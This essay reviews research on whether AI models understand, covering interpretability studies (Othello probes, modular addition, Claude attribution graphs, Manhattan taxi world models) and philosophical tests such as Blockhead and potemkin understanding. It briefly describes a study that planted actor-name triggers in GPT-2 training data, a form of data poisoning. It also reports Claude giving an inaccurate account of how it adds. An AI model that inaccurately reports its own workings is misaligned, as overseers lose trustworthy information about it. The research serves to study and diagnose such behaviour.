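A probe still can't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activity until the probe decoded a different disc on one chosen square, repeated this in the later layers, and checked which moves the model predicted. They counted one error for each move that the model wrongly included or left out, given the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the altered board, the average fell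 from 2.59 to 0.06. So the model's predictions depended on its representation of the board, which is the exploitation that Shea and Williams require.

Li and colleagues inferred from the poor results of linear probes that the representation was essentially nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a closely related linear representation in the same model. The paper's probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the wrong variable.

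### Adding by rotation

The Othello experiments located a representation but did not show how the model computes legal moves from it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole procedure a network uses for a simpler task. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it had to compute the sums for the rest.

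The method is easier to follow with 7 numbers, from 0 to 6. The sum 5 + 4 is 9, which wraps round to 2. The network's algorithm would compute this as follows.

1. It places each number on a circle. One step is 360° ÷ 7, or 51.4°, so 5 sits at A = 257.1° and 4 sits at B = 205.7°. The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine: −0.223 and −0.975 for A, and −0.901 and −0.434 for B.
2. It combines the two angles by multiplying and adding these values:
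   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975
   
   These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. The wrapping happens automatically, because 257.1° + 205.7° is a full turn plus 102.9°.
3. It gives every possible answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The score is highest when C equals the combined angle. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and all the others score below zero.
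4. It does the same on other circles with different step sizes, and adds up the scores. With steps twice as large, 2 scores 1 again but its neighbours score −0.22. The totals are now 2 for the right answer and 0.40 for the closest rivals.

The last step matters much more with 113 numbers. On a single circle with steps of 3.2°, the right answer would score 1 and its immediate neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could make a neighbour score higher. The trained network used five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

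This account has more complete support than most claims about the inside of a network. Nanda and colleagues tested it by ablation, which means removing parts of the network's computation. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, and performance improved slightly when they instead removed the other 95% of frequencies. The formula in step 3, summed over the five circles, also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

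A network can fail a test even though it contains a correct general procedure, and this one did so for a while during training. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump called grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism had formed gradually before the jump, which came when a built-in penalty on large weights cleared away the remaining memorised answers.

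### Tracing one answer through a language model

Large language models are harder to analyze. On the usual view, a single unit responds to many unrelated things because the model represents more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic trace a model's computation. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce parts of that computation using replacement units. Training keeps only a few of these units active at once, and each tends to stand for one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active unit contributes to every later one, and draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph. The graph starts with millions of arrows, which the researchers prune to those that account for most of the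 computation.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a medical prompt about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for. Its top answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure.

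The main arrows from the symptoms to "visual disturbances" passed through a feature for preeclampsia, a condition not named in the prompt. They would have run straight from the symptoms to the answer if the model had produced these answers only because the words often occur near the words in the prompt. A feature for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, was also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's top suggestion changed to "decreased appetite", which fits the rival diagnosis.

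The intervention makes this much stronger evidence than the graph alone. A graph comes from a substitute network that only approximately matches the original, and whatever the substitute misses is grouped into "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Each graph also describes only one prompt. The result is evidence of how the model handled this patient, and perhaps similar ones, but little evidence of how it handles unusual-looking cases of preeclampsia.

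The same method showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is about 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't what the model had done, so a model's explanation of how it works is weaker evidence than an examination of its internals.

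### One calculator for months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" When the period added was no longer than a full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

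To find the month six months after August, Llama first treats August as 8 and computes 6 + 8 = 14, and its later layers convert 14 into February. It doesn't rotate around a circle of months the way the small network does with its numbers. Earlier studies had found that language models represent the months in a circle, in calendar order, and Llama has this circle where it processes the word "August". But probes couldn't reliably find a circle at the place and layer where the model combines the month with the number.

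The evidence comes from patching, an intervention that copies activity from one run of a model into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into unrelated questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, sometimes 114.

The addition was traced to 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in their part of layer 18. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups that work with circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, which suit decimal numbers rather than months or weekdays. For 18 + 4, the group for 2 encodes that the answer is even, and the group for 20 encodes that it leaves a remainder of 2 when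 divided by 20. Answers of 2 and 42 would leave the same remainder, but the larger circles can distinguish them from 22.

Beckmann and Queloz's principled understanding requires one procedure that covers many facts, and this is a good candidate because the same units serve four kinds of question. But the model often computes the correct sum and still answers wrongly. Asked for the month twenty months after October, it gave a wrong answer, although patching showed that it had correctly computed 30. Patching recovered the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model got wrong. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts sums into months, and they studied only one model.

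### The Manhattan taxi model

The hardest case to interpret so far is a set of three transformers that learned to navigate Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N NW E". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and the third on 91 million random walks that ended at the destination.

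The models did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, meaning that a street led that way. The shortest-route model found the shortest route 97% of the time between places that were never paired in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal next moves is weak evidence that a network contains a map. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

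They therefore devised stricter tests, which look only at a model's outputs. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. On this "compression" test, a perfect map would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, and neither of the others scored above 0.10.

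They also tried to draw each model's implied map from the routes it produced for 6,400 pairs of places, adding a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors would not explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate gave a much more accurate map.

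Finally, they forced the models to take detours. The shortest-route model completed only 8% of its rides legally when they replaced one in ten of its moves with a random legal turn. The random-walk model still performed well under this test, but its success rate fell to 51% when they replaced three-quarters of its moves with the legal turn it rated least likely. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

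Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over many visits and subtracted its overall average, which gave a direction characteristic of that intersection in the space of possible activity. The direction that best matched the current activity correctly identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

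To test whether the model used these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. Just before its last turn, they subtracted the direction for its true intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the same destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the turn that was right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

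They tested for streets in two ways. First, they inserted an intersection's direction, supplied a move, and looked at which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Second, they used probes to predict the next intersection from the model's activity on ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time, even for starting intersections they had not been trained on.

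The model also contained a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but success on the longest journeys fell from 94% to 23%, which suggests that knowing the streets and reaching a destination are separate abilities.

Although the model had a good map, it produced a very bad one. Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to how it tracks its position. The directions for thousands of intersections overlap, with most of their variation in 244 dimensions. If the signal for the true intersection weakens and noise builds up, the direction for a wrong intersection can become more active and promote a turn that doesn't exist at the true one. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions.

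The strict tests happen to create the conditions for such errors. In the test used to reconstruct the map, which the second study calls the stress test, destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of these rides. More than half of these failures came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, a situation that accounts for 0.1% of training. Detours create similar situations, and 25.6% of rides with detours included an illegal move. For the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. Both routes led to the correct shared intersection inside the model every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose later, as the continuations grew long.

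As a check, they strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of stress rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These improvements support the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Either the repair is crude or weak position signals are only part of the cause.

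The second study shows that an incoherent map can't be inferred from incoherent routes, but only for the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues got very different results when they ran the same measurements on the other two models.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded | Streets recovered by probe | Stress rides without an illegal move | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
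| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

For the first two models, the original verdict still looks about right. They have a usable sense of direction but, as far as anyone has found, a poor map. However, a trained probe could read the shortest-route model's position 92.3% of the time, yet changing the model's internal state along that probe's directions to relocate the taxi worked in only 20.5% of trials. The model contains the position information, but there is little sign that it uses it in that form.

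The failures are also real, whatever their cause. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map as being able to produce all the valid routes and no others, and the random-walk model still does not meet that definition. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether having a map depends on what the model produces or on what it contains.

Other results suggest that the quality of a model's internal map and how reliably the model uses it can vary separately. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained smaller models on the same random walks for longer. Beckmann and colleagues found that these smaller models made illegal moves on only about 3% of stress rides, although by most measures their maps were no better than the large model's.

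Training data seems to matter more than size. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to two of the Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well and kept playing legally after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed almost at once. Expert games and shortest routes both leave out most of the situations that a player or driver moving at random would meet.

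### Several mechanisms for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that much research on circuits assumes without proof that an ability has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism behind it. The paper examined how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

The experiment searched for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Two of the circuits it found had perfect accuracy but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections, which is evidence that the model had more than one circuit for the task. Queloz and Beckmann add that three connections at first looked like a common core, but for each of them, the search could find a working circuit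 that left it out.

This shows that several circuits are each sufficient, but not that all of them are active when the model runs normally, since switching off the rest of a network is a drastic change. In one experiment closer to normal conditions, researchers suppressed one of the components that copy the name "Mary" into GPT-2's answer, and backup components in later layers took over.

Mechanisms can also compete. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model with a circuit that correctly detects whether an argument is logically valid, and other mechanisms that respond to whether its statements are plausible. The plausibility mechanisms outweigh the logical circuit, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

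If models work like this, two natural inferences from mechanistic evidence fail. Queloz and Beckmann call the first the *localisation fallacy*:

1. In some cases, a model performs a task using a circuit C that suits it well.
2. In other cases, C is inactive.
3. So in those other cases, no suitable mechanism produces the answers.
4. So the model does not understand the subject in those cases, and perhaps not at all.

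The third step follows only if C is the model's only suitable mechanism, and the GPT-2 results show that such an assumption can be false. If Llama's 28 units stayed inactive on some sum, the model might still be adding properly by other means.

The other inference is the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*:

1. A model's answers depend partly on a crude rule of thumb.
2. The rule would not be good enough by itself.
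3. So no suitable mechanism produces the answers.
4. So the answers do not show understanding.

Claude's addition is a counterexample to the third step. Neither "about 92" nor "ends in 5" is enough to determine the sum, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This combination works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. The reliability of the whole mechanism therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are across many sums, which can't be determined just by finding a rule of thumb inside it.

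Both arguments are only reasons not to conclude that the model lacks understanding. If C is inactive, the possibility of another good mechanism isn't evidence that one exists. Someone who credits the model with understanding in those cases still has to find that mechanism, or at least show that the model's answers stay correct on varied new problems. Otherwise no discovery about the model's internals could count against their claim.

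### Limits of the methods

A network with a simple mechanism can look disorderly when it is analysed with the wrong mathematics. Small transformers can also learn multiplication modulo a prime number, but the method of analysis that worked for addition seemed to show a jumble of every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the network was turning multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which reduces to 3. An analysis based on these exponents showed a few clean frequencies.

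Interventions can mislead in both directions. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment that set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, after which the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but at a strength that never occurs in ordinary use. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify Llama's number features tenfold to steer its answers, and they suggest these features may not fully control what later layers do.

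A failed intervention isn't decisive either. As Beckmann and colleagues trained a small taxi model, the success rate of their street-insertion test, counting the top five candidates, fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, even though probes recovered more of the streets and the model drove better. They suspect that the model had come to rely on several past positions, which this artificial test doesn't supply. They now treat success on the test as evidence that a model represents the streets, but don't treat failure as evidence that it doesn't.

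Scale is another obstacle. The fullest accounts concern networks that do one small task, and the findings from language models cover a few prompts or a single skill. Such findings can show that a model has a suitable mechanism for a particular task, but showing that it has none would require something closer to a complete inventory of its mechanisms. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why a team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of work it can test on practical tasks.

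## Ability-based accounts and the performances they require

On an ability-based account, a system's internals matter only because they affect what it can do. No one has identified all the mechanisms in a large language model, but people can learn a good deal about what it does by talking to it.

### From use to conversation

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. According to Chen and colleagues, others extended this to understanding, so that someone understands the word "bottle" when they can use it appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head, so the view conflicts with model-based accounts.

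Gilbert Ryle held a similar view of the mind in general. According to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ryle held that brittleness is merely the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. By the same reasoning, understanding long division is just the fact that someone would get the right answers, rather than a hidden state that causes those answers.

The Turing test applies this approach to machines. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Alan Turing was interested in whether machines can think, but the idea extends easily to understanding. A machine would understand English if it could hold a conversation as well as an English speaker.

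Block objects that this makes the verdict depend on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out "father" and might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a better version of the view, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

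### Which abilities?

Conversation covers so much that it gives little guidance about any one target. The philosopher Alison Hills is more specific about what it takes to understand *why* something happened. Suppose that a pipe burst because the water in it froze, since water expands as it freezes. On Hills's account, someone who understands why the pipe burst can, in the right circumstances:

1. follow a plumber's explanation of why it burst
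2. explain why it burst in their own words
3. conclude that the pipe probably burst, on hearing that the water in it froze
4. conclude that a full glass bottle probably cracked, on hearing that the water in it froze
5. give the frozen water as the explanation, on hearing that the pipe burst
6. give the frozen water as the explanation, on hearing that the bottle cracked

Hills describes understanding why something happened as having the relationship between the cause and the effect under one's control. She also requires a correct belief about the cause. For example, someone who understands why a pipe burst must believe, correctly, that it burst because the water froze. A purely ability-based account of machine understanding has to drop this requirement or reduce the belief to further abilities.

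A system could do much of what this list requires by repeating the sentence "frozen water bursts pipes". The bottle is a better test because the sentence doesn't mention bottles, but a system that had learned only that freezing breaks containers would also pass. That system would fail with cooking oil, which shrinks as it solidifies. Hills asks for success in *similar* cases, so the result depends heavily on which similar cases the tester thinks of.

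On Henk de Regt's account, as *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) summarises it, scientists understand a phenomenon when they explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who finds the molecular theory of gases intelligible can see without an equation that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

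A program that only solves the gas equations would fail de Regt's test, which requires an answer "without exact calculation". But the program could find out whether the pressure rises with temperature by calculating it at two temperatures and comparing the results. If only the answer matters, this should arguably count. Because the test also restricts how the system gets its answer, de Regt's account is not purely ability-based when applied to machines.

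According to the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt's kind of understanding requires neither subjective awareness nor a true theory, which makes it convenient for comparing people with machines. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Gonzalez Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which de Regt co-wrote, proposes a framework for such comparisons that covers humans, machine learning models, and humans working with models. Its questions have three levels: retrieving information, arranging it into an explanation, and inferring how things would differ in other circumstances. For the gas, the questions might be what the pressure is, why it rises with heat, and what would happen if the container could stretch.

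### What a finite test can establish

An ability is a disposition, which means that it concerns what a system would do and not just what it has done. To state one precisely, we need a range of cases and a standard of success. Let P(x) be how often case x comes up within the range, and let correct(x) be 1 if the system would handle x correctly and 0 if it wouldn't. The system's reliability over the range is then

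a = Σ P(x) × correct(x)

where the sum runs over every case in the range. A test samples some of the cases and estimates a.

Suppose a system gets all 300 randomly chosen cases right. A system that is 99% reliable would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is good evidence that the system is more than 99% reliable over the range from which the testers drew the cases. It could still fail every case outside that range.

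It can be hard to say which range matters. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor considering an AI model's diagnosis of a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a benchmark, but the doctor wants to know how well it does on patients like this one. Which patients are relevantly similar depends on the cause of the illness, which the doctor is still trying to find out.

This is a serious practical problem and one reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't refute ability-based accounts. Understanding could consist in an ability that is hard to verify, just as a bridge's strength consists in the load it would bear, even if nobody can safely test that limit.

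A system can also have an ability that it doesn't display. Block distinguishes a disposition to do something from the capacity to do it, whose exercise may also depend on internal conditions. An intelligent person who is paralysed, or who has decided to act stupid, still has the capacity to reply sensibly. A language model that developers have trained to refuse questions about explosives may likewise keep the capacity to answer them. An ability-based account should be about capacities, or it will wrongly treat every refusal as a failure to understand.

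### Blockhead

Block argues that even with all these repairs, the right capacity is not enough. His counterexample, which other philosophers named Blockhead, is a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies.

A typist can produce only a finite number of different texts in an hour. Some of these read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. Block imagines that a huge team of programmers has listed all such conversations, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say, and that a machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on for the rest of the hour.

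Block's target is intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason. Applied to understanding, the argument is:

1. On an ability-based account, a system understands English if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. Blockhead has this capacity, at least for an hour.
3. Blockhead doesn't understand English.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for understanding.
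5. So whether a system understands depends partly on how it produces its replies.

Block supports the third premise with a story about chess. Jones seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each one's moves against the other. His good moves are evidence of the grandmasters' intelligence, not his own. Likewise, if Blockhead makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, so Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

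The example doesn't depend on typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of pictures of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could in principle list a sensible action for each one and install the list in a robot.

Block's argument rules out only one kind of process. He accepts that a system can be intelligent without working like a human, and he would count Martians with quite different internal processes as intelligent.

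### Replies to Blockhead

One reply is to demand generalisation. Blockhead's list runs out after an hour, whereas an English speaker can keep talking, so the two have different abilities. Block answers that people can't talk forever either, and that the programmers could make a list for a conversation of any fixed length, including one as long as a human lifetime.

The defender can respond that people *would* be able to continue if they didn't die or run out of memory. Block accepts that this may well be true, but points out that this response relies on people having language mechanisms that would keep working if something else supplied more memory. A strict behaviourist can't appeal to such mechanisms, and a less strict defender who does so makes the account partly about what is inside the system.

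Another reply is that Blockhead is impossibly large. Block assumes that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. There are then (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to everything the judge might say shortens the list, but if the judge says 50 sentences, it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

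Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. A very big list is logically possible, unlike a four-sided triangle. The view that understanding just *is* a certain capacity is a claim about what understanding consists in, so an imaginary case can refute it.

The size reply is much better as a point about real systems. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it couldn't hold even one bit for each of Block's 10¹⁵ possible opening sentences. If it replies sensibly to nearly all of them, it isn't using a complete list. But this argument uses good performance as evidence about what happens inside the network, which is consistent with a model-based account.

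The defender could build the size limit into the definition and say that understanding is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Block considers this proposal for intelligence and makes two objections. First, it adds a condition on internal processing, and Block was arguing that such a condition is needed. Second, human thought may only postpone exponential growth for long enough to be useful, in which case a strict version of the condition would exclude humans.

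Finally, the defender can accept that Blockhead understands English. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that a robot that did everything essential to speaking a language would deserve the same credit as a human speaker, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. One could also say that the machine and its programmers understand English together, much as in the systems reply to Searle. But Block thinks the strings could logically have arisen by accident, in which case there would be no programmers to share the credit.

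It is consistent to accept that Blockhead understands, but many people will find that conclusion unacceptable. For them, Blockhead refutes the claim that understanding is nothing more than an ability. It gives much less reason to distrust abilities as a standard for systems that someone could build. The realistic worry is a machine Block mentions in passing, which combines a few stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's.

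### From a score to an ability

Testers try to catch such tricks by changing the questions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy, and introduce it with a student who does well on their own tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor now suspects that the student memorised the answers. For a model M and a capability C, the inference is:

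1. If M has C, M should succeed across all the types of task for which C is enough.
2. M fails at one of these tasks.
3. So C is no longer the best explanation of M's successes, and we should be less confident that M has C.

How much less confident depends on how likely the failure would be if M did have C. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that we start out 70% confident. If a model with the capability would fail the new task 10% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time, a failure should reduce our confidence to

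(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%

But suppose the new task is hard for some unrelated reason, so that even a model with the capability would fail 55% of the time. The same calculation then gives 68%, so the failure provides almost no evidence about whether the model has the capability.

Grzankowski and colleagues think such difficulties are common. They use Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capability, and performance, the observed behaviour. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". This problem is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count, and it is easy to check for by giving the model the letters one at a time. An excuse that yields no such testable prediction should carry much less weight.

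They define competence in terms of internal representations and inferences. Someone with an ability-based account can't simply adopt that definition, but can still say that the model would count correctly if it received the letters separately, and that this is an ability too.

People also make systematic mistakes without lacking the relevant capability. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues see a similar mistake in language models' answers to an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have continued to give this answer even when the riddle says that the mother died instead. The parallel shows that such a mistake doesn't prove an inability to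 reason, though it would matter a lot if models made it more often than people do.

It is also difficult to say how different a new question must be. If only the names in a familiar puzzle change, a model may still be able to use a memorised answer, but changing everything may test some other ability. Testers also have to decide how finely to divide abilities. If a model solves equations in x but not in other letters, they could say that it lacks the ability to solve equations, or that it has the narrower ability to solve equations in x.

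Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the robustness strategy can be informative but doesn't make a decisive case against language models. This seems right for single failures. A broad pattern of failures across tasks with different incidental difficulties is harder to explain away, because each failure would need a separate explanation.

The choice of standard matters as well as the range. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The benchmark measures only the ability to write code that passes the tests, which is different from the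 ability to write code that a maintainer would accept.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams for people work partly because people's misunderstandings are predictable. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will reveal the mistake when they define one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a formal argument that language models' misunderstandings may not be predictable in this way.

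An interpretation of a concept is a function that sorts possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid ones, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* set is a smallest set of questions with this property: if a human interpretation agrees with f* on all of them, it agrees with f* everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with f* on the keystone questions but disagrees with it on some others. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

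Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, generate new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to use one, it wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

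The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the paper doubles that error rate so that 1 represents chance performance. The models therefore got about 27% of the classification questions wrong. A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates, but the paper describes only the classification rate as doubled.

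The post's better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make such mistakes. They did check whether a single definition was too easy a keystone by also requiring several correct classifications, which made later success only modestly more likely.

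In another test, models generated an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it fit the concept. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. An unfair question is a less plausible explanation for these conflicts, because both answers came from the same model.

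In Hills's terms, these models could explain in their own words but were much less reliable at applying the explanation to new cases. On an ability-based account that allows for degrees, they should count as having partly understood the concepts, rather than as having had only an illusion of understanding. The study still undermines the common practice of testing one ability and assuming that the rest come with it, as they usually do in people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appears to be no published re-run on 2026 models.

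### Shortcuts and altered questions

A model can also succeed by using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, which researchers call shortcut learning. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted such a feature while training GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put certain actors' names into 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, with one actor appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, changing only the name.

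| Actor named in the review | Positive reviews correct | Negative reviews correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 84.1% | 69.9% | 77.0% |
| Actor who matches the review | 96.8% | 87.4% | 92.1% |
| Actor who conflicts with it | 54.3% | 33.4% | 43.9% |

When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every review with a conflicting name wrong. The model would have seemed excellent if the test reviews had had the same pattern as the training reviews.

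Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect largely to a few attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another. These heads responded to the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching them off greatly reduced the effect and did little other damage. So the model had some ability to judge reviews by their content, but the shortcut often overrode it.

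Counterfactual tasks try to separate memory from reasoning by changing a familiar rule. For example, a task might ask how many hours there are in two days if a day has 30 hours. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with such premises, and that of a model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that the models were reciting what they knew instead of applying the new rule. Both models are small, so this result doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

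A stronger model was less sensitive to a milder change. *A2RBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on abstract puzzles and then replaced the symbols, for example by turning every 0 into an "a". Accuracy fell from 39.3% to 34.8% with the new symbols, but stayed about the same on new variations of the original puzzles. The model's main problem was that it couldn't solve most of the puzzles in any form.

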